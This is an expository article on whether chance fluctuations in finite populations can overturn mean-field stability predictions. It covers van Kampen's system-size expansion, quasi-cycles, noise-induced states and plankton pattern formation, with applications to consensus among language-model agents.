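# Can chance fluctuations in a finite population of learning agents overturn a mean-field prediction of stability?

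## What does mean-field theory leave out when agents are finite in number?

Mean-field theory describes a large population by its averages rather than following every individual. A researcher writes an equation for the fraction of the population in each condition and works out where that fraction settles. Physicists developed the method for magnets, and others have since applied it to animals, traders and software. The equation is exact only for an infinite population. It therefore leaves open whether chance fluctuations can overturn a prediction of stable collective behaviour in a finite population of AI agents that learn from or imitate one another.

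The question comes from work on plankton. Butler and Goldenfeld (2009) showed in *Robust ecological pattern formation induced by demographic noise* that random births and deaths produce lasting patterns and oscillations where the averaged equations predict a uniform, steady population. Olla (2012) found in *Effect of demographic noise in a phytoplankton-zooplankton model of bloom dynamics* that this randomness can also shift shallow water from a yearly cycle without algal blooms to one with them, even though both cycles are stable in the averaged equations.

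### From chance choices to an equation

Suppose N agents each hold one of two opinions, A or B. At each step, one randomly chosen agent sees what the others hold and chooses again. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) ran this process with language models in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*. The selected agent received a list of the other agents and their current opinions, and replied with the opinion it would support. The opinions were meaningless letters, which the researchers shuffled to cancel any leaning towards one of them.

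Let m be the share of agents holding A minus the share holding B, so that m is 0 at an even split, +1 when everyone holds A and −1 when everyone holds B. For every model but one, De Marzo and colleagues found that the probability of choosing A closely followed an S-shaped curve:

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

The number β, called the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At β = 0 the agent in effect tosses a coin, and at very large β it almost always joins the bigger side.

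Averaging now takes one line. A single revision changes m, on average, by (tanh(βm) − m)/N. If N revisions make up one unit of time, so that each agent revises about once per unit, the average obeys

dm/dt = tanh(βm) − m

This equation no longer contains N or any randomness. Its fixed points, the states it leaves unchanged, are the solutions of m = tanh(βm). When β is below 1, the only fixed point is the even split, and it is stable, meaning that small disturbances die out. When β is above 1, the even split is still a fixed point, but small disturbances grow, and there are two new stable fixed points, one on each side of it. At β = 1.5 they lie at m ≈ ±0.86, where about 93 percent of the agents agree. Each of these two points has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the equation leads to it. Every population that starts with a majority for A, however slim, is in the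 basin of the A-dominated state.

If each revising agent instead copies another agent at random, gains and losses for A cancel on average, so dm/dt = 0. Every mixture is then a neutral fixed point, meaning that a disturbance neither grows nor dies out.

When agents have memories, a mean-field equation must track more than one number. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied language-model agents that meet in pairs, try to produce the same one of two words, and remember up to five past meetings. Each agent can be in any of 1,365 memory states, and the equation tracks the fraction of agents in each. Full agreement on either word was usually a fixed point. To test its stability, the researchers computed the largest eigenvalue of the equation near that point, which is the rate at which the most persistent small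 disturbance grows (if positive) or shrinks (if negative). For GPT-4o agents choosing between "her" and "his", the values were −0.77 and −0.62, so agreement on either word was stable. For Llama 3.1 70B agents choosing between "he" and "she", they were +0.06 and −0.18, so only agreement on "she" was stable. A few combinations gave zero to within rounding error, which indicates neither growth nor decay.

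### What the averaging removes

When β = 0, every agent chooses by tossing its own fair coin. The share choosing A is ½ on average, but it varies between populations with a standard deviation of 1/(2√N), which is 5 percentage points for 100 agents and 0.5 for 10,000. This 1/√N scaling is the basic measure of what mean-field theory leaves out. Ecologists call the randomness demographic noise because in their models it comes from births and deaths. In these experiments with AI agents, it comes from chance in who meets whom and in the answer each agent generates.

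Imitation makes the fluctuations larger but doesn't change how they scale with population size. When β is just below 1, the pull back towards an even split is weak, and the typical deviation grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − β). At β = 0.9, a population of 10,000 typically deviates by about 1.6 percentage points instead of 0.5. Agents whose errors are correlated for some other reason, such as running on the same underlying model, can also fluctuate like a much smaller group of independent agents.

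The master equation describes the population completely, including every chance event, by giving the rate at which the probability of each possible population state changes. For 100 memoryless agents with two options, there are 101 states, one for each possible number of agents holding option A. The probability of finding exactly 60 such agents rises as populations with 59 or 61 move to 60, and falls as populations with 60 move away.

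McKane, Biancalani and Rogers (2012), in *Stochastic pattern formation and spontaneous polarisation*, review how the mean-field equation follows from the master equation. Multiplying the master equation by the number of individuals and summing over all states gives an exact equation for the average. That equation generally contains terms such as the average of tanh(βm), and the mean-field derivation replaces the average of the function with the function of the average. This introduces no error when all the probability is at a single value of m, as in the infinite limit, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. For example, if half of a set of runs settle at 93 percent for A and half at 93 percent for B, the average is an even split, but no run is near it.

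One also cannot recover the noise from the averages. McKane and colleagues stress that many random processes share the same average, so one has to start from the rules the individuals follow. For example, the copying agents above obey dm/dt = 0, and so do agents that never change their minds. A finite population of copying agents will eventually reach complete agreement, while the other population stays as it is.

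### Five effects of noise

Demographic noise can scatter the population around a stable state, sustain cycles or patterns around that state, move the population from one stable state to another, create states that the mean-field equation does not have, or fix one outcome by chance when the averages favour none. People describe all five effects as noise "breaking" mean-field theory, but that description fits some of them much better than others.

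Chance fluctuations can blur a mean-field prediction without contradicting it. A population of N agents fluctuates around the fixed point by an amount proportional to 1/√N, and the mean-field equation gives the centre of those fluctuations.

More surprisingly, a finite population can keep cycling even when mean-field theory predicts that it will settle down. In *Predator-prey cycles from resonant amplification of demographic stochasticity*, McKane and Newman simulated predators and prey whose averaged equations settle to constant numbers. With N = 3,200 (a count that includes empty places as well as animals), a typical single run went on cycling. The average of 500 runs was almost indistinguishable from the mean-field solution, because the runs cycled out of step and cancelled one another. The cycles persist because of resonance. After a single disturbance, the population would oscillate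 for a while and come to rest, but random births and deaths keep disturbing it at all frequencies, and it responds most strongly near its own. The resulting quasi-cycles still shrink as 1/√N, but they are much larger at any given N than they would be without resonance. Butler and Goldenfeld's plankton patterns are the same effect in space. In both cases the fixed point is stable because each disturbance dies out, but new disturbances keep the population from staying there. The two-option agents described above cannot produce quasi-cycles, because their state is a single number that returns to its resting value without oscillating. Agents with memories have many interacting quantities, so they might.

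Escape from one stable state to another also leaves the mean-field equations valid. At β = 1.5, a population with 93 percent for A will stay close to that level for a long time. Eventually, enough agents will happen to choose B in quick succession to carry m below zero, and from there the average pull leads to the opposite majority. This doesn't contradict the prediction of stability, which covers only small disturbances. A state that can be left in this way is called metastable, and the average wait before the population leaves it is the escape time. The escape time usually grows exponentially with N, so doubling the population roughly squares the wait. Olla's switch from the no-bloom to the bloom cycle is an example of such an escape.

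Noise-induced states do contradict the mean-field equation. *Noise-Induced Bistable States and Their Mean Switching Time in Foraging Colonies* (Biancalani, Dyson and McKane, 2013) models an ant colony with two identical food sources. An ant at one source can recruit an ant from the other, and occasionally an ant changes source by itself, at a rate ε that is small compared with recruitment. Recruitment works equally in both directions, so it drops out of the average. The spontaneous changes leave a weak pull towards an even split, which is the only fixed point and is stable. Yet a colony smaller than about 1/ε spends most of its time with nearly all its ants at one source, occasionally switching to the other. In simulations with ε = 1/1,000, a colony of 500 ants stayed mostly near the extremes, while a colony of 1,500 stayed mostly near the even split.

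This happens because the strength of the noise depends on how the ants are split between the two sources. *Noise-induced manifolds* (2026) describes recruitment as neutral copying, which produces no noise when every ant is at the same source and the most noise at an even split, where ants from different sources meet most often. Noise therefore drives a small colony away from an even split but barely disturbs it once nearly all the ants are at one source. In ordinary escape, noise moves the population between two states that the mean-field equation already contains, and a larger population only switches less often. Here the two states disappear above the critical population size. Below that size, the colony is least likely to be found at the even split, the only state that is stable in the equation. The equation still gives the right average over many colonies, because as many favor one source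 as the other.

If the ants never changed source by themselves, full agreement would be an absorbing state, one that the population cannot leave. The copying agents are in this situation, and the last effect is that chance decides which option they agree on. Suppose 60 of 100 agents start with A. The mean-field equation keeps the share at 60 percent, but in a single run the share wanders until everyone agrees, on A with probability 0.6 and on B with probability 0.4. The average over runs stays at exactly 60 percent, so the equation predicts the average correctly but not the outcome of any single run. From an even split, 100 agents need about 70 revisions each to reach agreement, and 10,000 need about 7,000. This contradicts the prediction of an unchanging mixture, but it does not overturn a prediction of stability, because the mixture was only neutral, not stable. Chance also decides which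 option wins when β is well above 1 and the population starts at an even split, as it did in De Marzo and colleagues' simulations, although the equation keeps that population evenly split.

In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) calls this process memetic drift when it occurs among language-model agents, after genetic drift in biology. In Tanaka's model, each agent holds a probability for every label and adjusts it towards the messages it receives. A population that starts perfectly undecided would stay undecided if agents sent one another their full probabilities, but it moves towards agreement if each agent sends a single label drawn from those probabilities, even though the average message is the same. Drift competes with selection, the effect of a systematic bias. When GPT-4o agents had to choose between the names "Dog" and "Cat", the winner varied from run to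 run in groups of 8, whereas in groups of 800 a weak bias made "Cat" win consistently.

How much these effects matter depends on the population size and the length of time considered. A large enough population follows the mean-field equation arbitrarily closely over a fixed period, but rare events will eventually occur in a population of any fixed size. *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* (2024) points out that mean-field analysis is of limited use if it is accurate only for astronomically large N. In Flint and colleagues' simulations, the population size at which the winning word became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words.

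Behaviour can also change with population size because the agents' individual rule changes, not only because of noise. De Marzo and colleagues found that for most models β fell in sufficiently large groups, meaning that agents followed the majority less closely when given a longer list of opinions. Larger groups therefore failed to coordinate partly because the individual rule had changed, and with it the mean-field equation. Isolating demographic noise requires keeping the rule fixed while N varies. Flint and colleagues did this by recording each model's word probabilities for every memory state and using the same table at every population size.

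### Learning in training and adapting in context

"Learning" covers two processes that noise affects differently. One is training, in which an algorithm makes lasting changes to an agent's weights, the numerical parameters of its neural network. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) reports that populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 neural agents developed shared names through interactions that also trained them. Communication succeeded 99.0, 97.4 and 95.9 percent of the time, respectively. The researchers attribute this slight decline to agents having more partners and knowledge taking longer to spread.

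Deployed language-model agents usually keep the same weights, but the text they are given changes as they receive a record of past meetings or messages from other agents. De Marzo and colleagues' agents had no memory and responded only to the current list. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), agents act on fixed tables of probabilities taken from Flint and colleagues, and only their memories change, over as many as 100,000 rounds. Agents with fixed weights can still imitate each other strongly. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that language models from seven families tend to repeat the majority choice in their memory, and that larger models do so more strongly. One agent's arbitrary choice thus becomes evidence for the next agent, a loop Tanaka calls mutual in-context learning.

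A fixed model with a short memory is easier to analyze mathematically than a network in training. It has a finite number of states, so a master equation applies to it directly, whereas a network in training has a vast number of continuously varying weights that a theory must first reduce to a few quantities. Chance events can also persist much longer when they alter a network's weights. An agent that remembers only five meetings loses all trace of a chance event after five more, unless the event has meanwhile influenced a partner, and clearing the agent's context erases its whole memory at once.

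The size of each adjustment also matters, both in training and in context. In Tanaka's approximation, the number of rounds drift takes to produce agreement is proportional to N/α², where α is the fraction of the way an agent moves towards each message it receives. If agents move only a tenth of the way, drift takes a hundred times as many rounds to produce agreement as it does when they adopt each message outright.

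## How does van Kampen's system-size expansion work, and where does it fail?

The master equation is exact, but researchers can rarely solve it. In the 1960s and 1970s, the physicist Nico van Kampen worked out how to expand it in powers of 1/√N. The largest terms give the mean-field equation, and the next largest describe fluctuations around it. The 1/√N scaling and the factor 1/√(1 − β) quoted earlier for the two-option agents come from these terms.

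### The expansion for one variable

Take the N memoryless agents with options A and B again. Let n be the number holding A, x = n/N their share, and p(x) the probability that a revising agent chooses A. With N revisions per unit of time, switches from B to A happen at the rate N·W₊(x), where W₊(x) = (1 − x)p(x), because the revising agent must hold B and then choose A. Switches from A to B happen at the rate N·W₋(x), where W₋(x) = x(1 − p(x)). Each switch changes n by 1 and x by 1/N, so the master equation is

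dP(n)/dt = N·W₊((n−1)/N)·P(n−1) + N·W₋((n+1)/N)·P(n+1) − N·[W₊(n/N) + W₋(n/N)]·P(n)

Van Kampen's central step is an assumption about how large the fluctuations are:

n = Nφ(t) + √N·ξ

Here φ(t) is a smooth, non-random share and ξ is a random quantity whose typical size does not depend on N. Dividing by N gives x = φ + ξ/√N. *Approximate probability distributions of the master equation* (2014) points out that the expansion treats ξ as continuous even though n is a whole number.

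We then rewrite the master equation in terms of Π(ξ, t), the probability density of ξ. One agent's switch changes ξ by only 1/√N, so we can replace differences between neighbouring states with derivatives, using f(ξ ± 1/√N) = f ± f′/√N + f″/(2N) + …. The rates also vary little over the range of the fluctuations, so W(φ + ξ/√N) = W(φ) + ξW′(φ)/√N + …. The time derivative in the master equation is taken at fixed n, so ξ must decrease as φ increases, which adds −√N·(dφ/dt)·∂Π/∂ξ to the left-hand side.

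What remains is to sort the terms by their power of N. Write A(x) = W₊(x) − W₋(x) for the average net flow towards option A, and B(x) = W₊(x) + W₋(x) for the total rate of switching. The largest terms are proportional to √N, and they balance only if

dφ/dt = A(φ)

This is the mean-field equation. For these agents A(φ) = p(φ) − φ, which becomes the earlier tanh(βm) − m once m = 2φ − 1. The terms that do not contain N give

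∂Π/∂t = −A′(φ)·∂(ξΠ)/∂ξ + ½B(φ)·∂²Π/∂ξ²

This is the linear noise approximation. It is a Fokker–Planck equation, the general name for an equation in which a probability density drifts and spreads. Near a stable fixed point A′ is negative, so the first term pulls deviations back, while the second spreads them out. The solution is a Gaussian. Multiplying by ξ² and integrating shows that the variance obeys d⟨ξ²⟩/dt = 2A′⟨ξ²⟩ + B, so at a stable fixed point φ* it settles at

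Var(x) = B(φ*) / (2N·|A′(φ*)|)

Fluctuations are therefore large where agents switch often or where the pull back to equilibrium is weak. At an even split with β below 1, B = ½ and A′ = β − 1, which gives a variance of 1/(4N(1 − β)), as before. At β = 1.5, around the state where 93 percent of agents choose A, the standard deviation is about 0.33/√N, or 3.3 percentage points for 100 agents. That is less than the 5 points for 100 agents choosing by coin toss, because few agents switch when nearly all of them agree.

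The tutorial *Approximation and inference methods for stochastic biochemical kinetics* (2016) derives the next terms in the expansion, which shift the average by an amount proportional to 1/N. The shift arises because A(x) is curved, so upward and downward deviations do not cancel exactly. For the 100 agents at β = 1.5, it lowers the average share by only about 0.2 percentage points.

### Kurtz's theorem and its time horizon

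Van Kampen assumed that ξ stays moderate, and Thomas Kurtz proved that it does over a fixed period. *Strong Gaussian approximation of metastable density-dependent Markov chains on large time scales* (Prodhomme, 2020) states the theorem for event rates that are N times a smooth function of the shares. As N grows, the share x(t) converges to φ(t) over the whole of a fixed period from 0 to T, and √N(x − φ) converges to the Gaussian process of the linear noise approximation. Adding that process, divided by √N, to φ(t) gives an approximation to x(t) whose error is smaller than C·log(N)/N with probability approaching 1.

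Kurtz's result fixes the time horizon T first and then takes the population size N to be large. The constant C grows exponentially with T, so for a given N the general guarantee holds only for a time of order log N.

The two-option agents show this limit when they start from an even split at β = 1.5. The even split is now unstable, and the linear noise approximation gives a variance of (eᵗ − 1)/(2N), where t is the number of revisions per agent. The standard deviation reaches 20 percentage points after about 2 revisions per agent for 100 agents, 7 for 10,000 and 11 for a million. By then most populations are moving towards a majority for A or for B, and a single Gaussian centred on the even split no longer describes them. The theorem still holds, because for any fixed T a sufficiently large population is still close to an even split.

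The approximation stays accurate for far longer near a stable fixed point, because the pull toward that point also shrinks the approximation's errors. Prodhomme proved that the error stays small compared with 1/√N for any time that grows more slowly than exp(c√N), whatever the constant c. If larger errors are acceptable, the approximation holds for any time that grows more slowly than exponentially in N.

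The linear noise approximation fails over exponentially long times, because by then rare, large deviations occur, and their probabilities are not Gaussian. It correctly gives the waiting time for a deviation of z standard deviations as roughly exp(z²/2) if the deviation is small relative to the population. For a deviation large enough to leave a metastable state, it generally gives the wrong exponent, so calculating escape times requires a different method.

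At a neutral fixed point, nothing pulls the population back after a fluctuation. For agents that copy one another, A = 0, and the predicted variance of the share, starting from an even split, is t/(2N) after t revisions per agent. This prediction grows without limit, but the variance of a share cannot exceed ¼, which the prediction reaches at t = N/2. The approximation therefore describes only the early part of the drift towards agreement.

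### Two variables and the origin of quasi-cycles

Quasi-cycles need at least two variables, which can spiral around their resting values instead of returning directly. McKane and Newman used a model of N places, each holding a predator, a prey animal or nothing. Prey reproduce into empty places, both species die at random, and a predator that eats a prey animal either reproduces into the prey's place or leaves it empty.

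Let u and v be the fluctuations in predators and prey, each multiplied by √N as ξ was. Van Kampen's substitution gives

du/dt = a₁₁u + a₁₂v + η₁(t)

dv/dt = a₂₁u + a₂₂v + η₂(t)

The four a's form the stability matrix of the mean-field equations, which determines how small disturbances grow or decay. The η's are white noise, random pushes of equal strength at every frequency. Their strengths come from the master equation. The η's are correlated because a predator that eats and reproduces adds one predator and removes one prey animal in the same event.

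With McKane and Newman's parameters, predators occupy 41 percent of places at the fixed point and prey occupy 10 percent. The matrix entries are a₁₁ = 0, a₁₂ ≈ 0.41, a₂₁ = −0.22 and a₂₂ = −0.1, so its eigenvalues are about −0.05 ± 0.30i. The real part gives the decay rate of a disturbance, and the imaginary part gives its frequency. After a single disturbance, the oscillation shrinks to about a third of its size in one cycle, which lasts about 21 time units.

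The strength of the resonance can be read from the power spectrum P(ω), which shows how much of the fluctuation occurs at each frequency ω. Taking the Fourier transform of the two equations gives, for the predators,

P(ω) = (c₀ + c₁ω²) / [(ω² − Ω₀²)² + Γ²ω²]

where Ω₀² = a₁₂|a₂₁| is the square of the natural frequency, Γ = |a₂₂| is the damping, and c₀ and c₁ depend on the noise strengths. Here Ω₀ = 0.3 and Γ = 0.1. At ω = Ω₀ the first term in the denominator vanishes, leaving only the damping term, which is small. The spectrum therefore has a peak close to the natural frequency, and weaker damping makes the peak higher and narrower. If the damping is too strong, with Γ² above about 2Ω₀², there is no peak away from zero frequency.

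The denominator is the same as for a damped mechanical oscillator under a periodic push, but white noise doesn't have to be tuned to the resonant frequency because it contains all frequencies. With these parameters, the peak is about 14 times as high as the spectrum at zero frequency. McKane and Newman identify the zero-frequency value with the naive 1/√N estimate. Their formula closely matched the spectrum of 500 simulated runs. The statistician M. S. Bartlett had proposed similar equations nearly fifty years earlier, but he missed the resonance and so expected much smaller cycles.

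The same equations give the total size of the fluctuations. For N = 3,200, the share of places with prey has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points around its average of 10 percent. If each place held prey independently with a probability of 10 percent, the standard deviation would be 0.5 percentage points.

With more variables, any pair of complex eigenvalues with a small negative real part can produce a similar peak. *Noise seeded oscillators* (2026) analyses a three-species model whose fixed point has one negative real eigenvalue and one complex pair with negative real parts. The mean-field equations predict damped oscillations, but two of the species kept oscillating in stochastic simulations.

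### How much weak damping amplifies noise

Suppose that the eigenvalues are −0.01 ± iω and that each of the two variables receives independent noise of unit strength:

du/dt = −0.01u − ωv + η₁(t)

dv/dt = ωu − 0.01v + η₂(t)

The rotation at frequency ω moves fluctuations back and forth between u and v without changing u² + v². Only damping and noise change the total, so each variable has a variance of 1/(2 × 0.01) = 50. Dividing by N gives the variance of the actual shares:

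Var = 1/(2 × 0.01 × N)

For 1,000 individuals, the variance is 0.05, so the standard deviation is about 0.22. The usual rule of thumb, 1/√N, gives 0.03. Here the standard deviation is about 7/√N, so it would take 50,000 individuals to bring it down to 0.03.

Damping this weak is a special condition. Among Flint and colleagues' GPT-4o agents, disturbances around agreement died out more than sixty times as fast, so noise of comparable strength would be amplified almost not at all. This comparison does not show whether learning algorithms come closer to the conditions needed for amplification.

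Noise can produce larger fluctuations than the eigenvalues' decay rates suggest. McKane and colleagues point to work on non-normal systems, in which one variable drives another much more strongly than it is driven in return. In these systems, even a small disturbance can grow considerably before it decays.

The linear noise approximation assumes small fluctuations, so it is least reliable where it predicts the most amplification. In this example, the standard deviation of 0.22 is not small for a quantity that must lie between 0 and 1, so the approximation may be inaccurate.

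### Telling quasi-cycles from limit cycles

Mean-field equations can also cycle without noise. In a Hopf bifurcation, a parameter change raises the real part of a complex pair of eigenvalues through zero, and the fixed point becomes unstable. In the simplest case, a limit cycle appears, a closed loop to which the population returns after a disturbance.

Boland, Galla and McKane (2008), in *How limit cycles and quasi-cycles are related in systems with intrinsic noise*, studied both kinds of cycle in the Brusselator, a standard model of an oscillating chemical reaction. The model has two reaction parameters, b and c. Its fixed point is stable when b is below 1 + c and gives way to a limit cycle when b is above that value. They found that the system returns to the limit cycle when noise pushes it off the loop, but nothing corrects a push forwards or backwards along the loop, so the timing of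 the cycle wanders further and further.

Golmohammadi, Zarei and Grilli (2023), in *The effect of demographic stochasticity on predatory-prey oscillations*, measured this wandering in the Rosenzweig–MacArthur model, in which each predator can eat only so much prey. Across 500 simulated runs, the variance of the cycle's phase grew in proportion to time, and more slowly in larger populations. Their formula gives a growth rate inversely proportional to N.

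Correlation time can distinguish quasi-cycles from limit cycles. *Fluctuation-driven Turing patterns* (2010) notes that it is short for quasi-cycles and infinite for limit cycles. In a finite population, the wandering phase makes a limit cycle's correlation time finite, but it is still long and increases with N. The same paper cites an analysis of animal records that found wolverine cycles are probably quasi-cycles, while the lynx and hare cycles in the Hudson's Bay Company's trapping records are most likely limit cycles.

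The distinction becomes less clear near the bifurcation. Gopal, Esposito and Meibohm (2025), in *Dissipation and fluctuations of CMOS ring oscillators close to criticality*, analysed an electronic circuit in which an odd number of inverters form a loop. Each inverter turns a high voltage into a low one and a low voltage into a high one, so the loop can't settle into a consistent pattern of high and low voltages, and above a critical supply voltage it oscillates. The noise comes from individual electrons crossing the transistors. The researchers found that noise causes oscillations even below the critical voltage, and that close enough to it, finite-size effects matter however large the circuit is. These oscillations also stay regular for an unusually short time, which grows less than proportionally with system size.

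A rough calculation explains the slower growth. At the bifurcation the linear damping is zero, and a much weaker damping, proportional to r³, limits a cycle of radius r. Balancing this against noise with a variance proportional to 1/N gives a radius proportional to N^(−1/4) and a correlation time proportional to √N. *Long time fluctuations at critical parameter of Hopf's bifurcation* (Aleandri and Dai Pra, 2024) proved that in this regime the fluctuations reduce to a fast rotation and a slowly changing radius, which follows the same form of random equation in all such systems.

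| | Typical size of the cycle | Time before it loses its rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-cycle, well below the bifurcation | proportional to 1/√N | independent of N |
| At the bifurcation | proportional to N^(−1/4) | proportional to √N |
| Limit cycle, well above the bifurcation | independent of N | proportional to N |

A researcher who can simulate the same rules at several population sizes can therefore classify an oscillation without knowing the mean-field equations. A single time series at one size is much harder to interpret.

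### Why the approximation fails near an instability

The variance formula divides by the damping, which is zero at the point where stability is lost, so it predicts infinite fluctuations there. Real fluctuations stay finite because the terms that the approximation drops become dominant.

For the two-option agents at β = 1, the linear pull towards an even split disappears and only a cubic one, −m³/3, remains. Keeping that term gives a standard deviation of about 5.4 percentage points for 10,000 agents, roughly the same as for 100 agents tossing coins. The linear formula is reliable only when 1 − β is much larger than 1/√N. For 10,000 agents, β = 0.9 easily meets this condition, but at β = 0.99 the two quantities are equal.

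Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The breakdown of linear quasi-cycles*, tested the approximation against exact simulations of the Rosenzweig–MacArthur model, with a system-size parameter of 1,000. The approximation matched the simulations when the prey's carrying capacity k was 1.6. At k = 1.99, just below the Hopf bifurcation at k = 2.0, it overestimated the peak of the prey spectrum about a hundredfold. They attribute this to nonlinear effects that limit the size of the cycles, and stress that large swings can end in extinction, an absorbing state that the linear theory ignores.

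The hundredfold figure probably overstates the failure. At k = 1.99, small disturbances take about 1,200 time units to decay by a factor of e, but each simulation ran for only 200. That is too short for the fluctuations to reach the full size the formula describes, and too short to resolve such a narrow peak.

Still, the linear prediction cannot be right there. It gives prey density a standard deviation of about 0.7 around a mean of 0.5, and a Gaussian that wide would put the density below zero about a quarter of the time.

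The expansion can also fail when a system has several stable states, because it places a single Gaussian around one solution φ(t). A population that switches between majorities for A and B has a distribution with two peaks, and correcting the width of one peak cannot produce the second. *Approximation and inference methods for stochastic biochemical kinetics* therefore rules out the expansion for systems with several stable states, except over short times.

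### When the noise depends on the state

The linear noise approximation also fixes the noise strength at B(φ*), its value at the fixed point. This causes little error if the population stays near that point and B changes slowly with φ, but a large error if the pull back toward the point is weak and B varies strongly between states.

McKane and colleagues give an example from cell biology, in which signalling molecules attach to a cell's membrane, recruit others to the same spot and slowly diffuse along it. The mean-field equations have a stable fixed point with the molecules spread evenly around the membrane, but in simulations the molecules can gather on one side. When diffusion is slow, it barely evens out their distribution, so noise carries the system far from the fixed point. The noise there also differs from the noise at the fixed point, because molecules recruit others to where they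 already are.

A calculation that kept this dependence gave the average distance between two molecules, and simulations agreed with it. The membrane molecules cluster if the combined distance they travel while on the membrane is small.

Such cases call for a different equation, which one obtains by expanding the master equation in the size of the jumps, 1/N, and stopping after the second derivative:

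∂P/∂t = −∂[A(x)P]/∂x + (1/2N)·∂²[B(x)P]/∂x²

This is also a Fokker–Planck equation, but it keeps the full functions A(x) and B(x), whereas the linear noise approximation replaces A(x) with a straight line and B(x) with a constant. For agents that copy one another, A = 0 and B = 2x(1 − x). In the nonlinear equation, the noise vanishes at x = 0 and x = 1, so a population that reaches complete agreement stays there. The linear version fixes B at ½, its value at x = ½, so the share can fall below 0 or rise above 1.

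Van Kampen distrusted the nonlinear equation because its derivation does not control the size of the terms it omits, and because the higher orders of his own expansion do not reproduce it. He concluded that any effect of its nonlinear terms was spurious.

Grima, Thomas and Straube (2011), in *How accurate are the non-linear chemical Fokker-Planck and chemical Langevin equations?*, showed that the nonlinear Fokker-Planck equation is more accurate than the linear noise approximation, at least for systems with a single stable state. The nonlinear equation gives averages correctly to order N^(−3/2), while the linear noise approximation is correct only to order N^(−1/2) and so misses the 1/N shift. In the two chemical systems they tested, the nonlinear equation's errors were typically below a few percent, even with only a few tens of molecules.

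The nonlinear equation also has weaknesses. When written for a single random path, it contains the square root of B(x), and in many chemical systems the path can fall below zero molecules, making the square root imaginary. The equation is also unreliable for predicting noise-induced states. According to *Approximation and inference methods for stochastic biochemical kinetics*, it reproduces the extra peaks that appear in small systems in some cases but not in others.

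## What does demographic noise do in plankton models?

A sea is too large to mix thoroughly, so a plankton model needs a separate population at each location, with organisms moving between neighbouring locations. Butler and Goldenfeld found noise-driven patterns in a model of this kind, and Olla (2012) described a switch to algal blooms in another, in *Demographic noise as a triggering mechanism for algal blooms*. Both studies derive the noise with van Kampen's expansion.

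### How diffusion can create a pattern

In 1952 Alan Turing showed that diffusion, which normally evens out differences, can also create patterns. His mechanism needs an activator that promotes its own growth and that of an inhibitor. The inhibitor must suppress both itself and the activator, and must spread faster than the activator. In plankton, the activator is phytoplankton (drifting algae) and the inhibitor is the herbivores that eat them. Where algae are dense, they multiply, and so do the herbivores feeding on them. The herbivores then spread beyond the clump and eat the algae around it, so the clump survives but cannot expand.

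Simon Levin and Lee Segel turned this idea into a plankton model in 1976. With a for the density of algae and h for that of herbivores, their equations are

∂a/∂t = ba + ea² − pah + Dₐ∇²a

∂h/∂t = pah − dh² + Dₕ∇²h

Here b is the algae's birth rate, p the rate of grazing and d the strength of competition among herbivores. The term ea² makes algae multiply faster where they are dense, and the last term in each line represents diffusion. Butler and Goldenfeld set b = d = e = ½ and p = 1. This gives a fixed point at a = 1/3 and h = 2/3, which is stable in well-mixed water.

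To see whether diffusion upsets it, consider a small ripple in both densities with wavenumber k, which is 2π divided by the wavelength. If we choose units in which Dₐ = 1 and write r for the ratio Dₕ/Dₐ, the ripple dies out as long as

Q(k) = 1/6 − (r/6 − 1/3)k² + rk⁴

is positive. The constant 1/6 reflects the stability of well-mixed water, and the k⁴ term reflects the smoothing of short ripples by diffusion. Only the middle term can be destabilising, and only if herbivores diffuse more than twice as fast as algae. For Q to reach zero at some wavelength, r has to be about 27.8.

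Few pairs of species are likely to differ that much. *Fluctuation-driven Turing patterns*, Butler and Goldenfeld's longer 2011 paper, cites plankton movement data in which the ratio for predators and their prey is around 10. At that ratio, mean-field theory predicts that the plankton will be spread evenly.

### How far noise extends the patterns

Below r = 27.8 every ripple dies out, but random births, deaths and movements keep creating new ones. The power of the slow fluctuations at wavenumber k is proportional to the noise strength divided by Q(k)², so ripples are strongest at wavelengths where Q is small. Butler and Goldenfeld call the result a quasi-pattern, by analogy with quasi-cycles. They count a pattern as present when the power spectrum peaks at a nonzero wavenumber, which requires only r > 2.48 with the same parameters. Noise thus lowers the required ratio by a factor of about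 eleven.

The threshold of 2.48 is for herbivores. The same calculation gives about 0.7 for algae, so algae should form a faint pattern even if both species diffuse equally fast. Algae also have a stronger peak. At r = 10, the formula gives them about twelve times as much power at the favoured wavelength as at very long wavelengths, compared with less than twice as much for herbivores. A sea with realistic diffusion rates could therefore have clear patches of algae but hardly any pattern in the herbivores.

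Physicists found the result surprising because fluctuations usually destroy order. In a 2010 commentary, the physicist Mehran Kardar pointed to the standard model of a magnet, for which mean-field theory overestimates the temperature at which order disappears. In the plankton model, mean-field theory underestimates order. Kardar attributed this to patterns from different runs canceling in the average, as quasi-cycles do. By then Biancalani, Fanelli and Di Patti had found the same effect in the Brusselator.

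Newer simulations support the theory. Mukherjee and Shih (2026), in *Effective hyperuniformity in time-integrated stochastic Turing patterns*, simulated the Levin–Segel model on a ring with about 1,000 organisms at each site. At r = 20 and r = 26, the linear noise approximation matched the simulations with no fitted parameters. The patterns never settled into a fixed arrangement. At r = 20, no single snapshot of the herbivores had a discernible favoured wavelength. A favoured wavelength appeared only when the researchers summed the densities over time.

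The approximation is less accurate when the fluctuations are large. In a two-dimensional simulation from the 2011 paper, run well inside the noise-driven region, the population of a patch ranged from 0 to 1,200. Butler and Goldenfeld concluded that their formula for the spectrum fails there, although the predicted wavelength should still be roughly right.

A quasi-pattern becomes fainter as the number of organisms in each well-mixed patch of sea grows. A patch is well mixed if it is small enough for an organism to diffuse across it before it typically reproduces, eats or dies. A larger sea has more patches, each as noisy as before, so the pattern survives even in an infinite sea. It disappears only if the population of each patch becomes infinite, which is the limit that gives the mean-field equations. The same distinction between local and total population applies to agents that interact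 mainly with their neighbours in a network.

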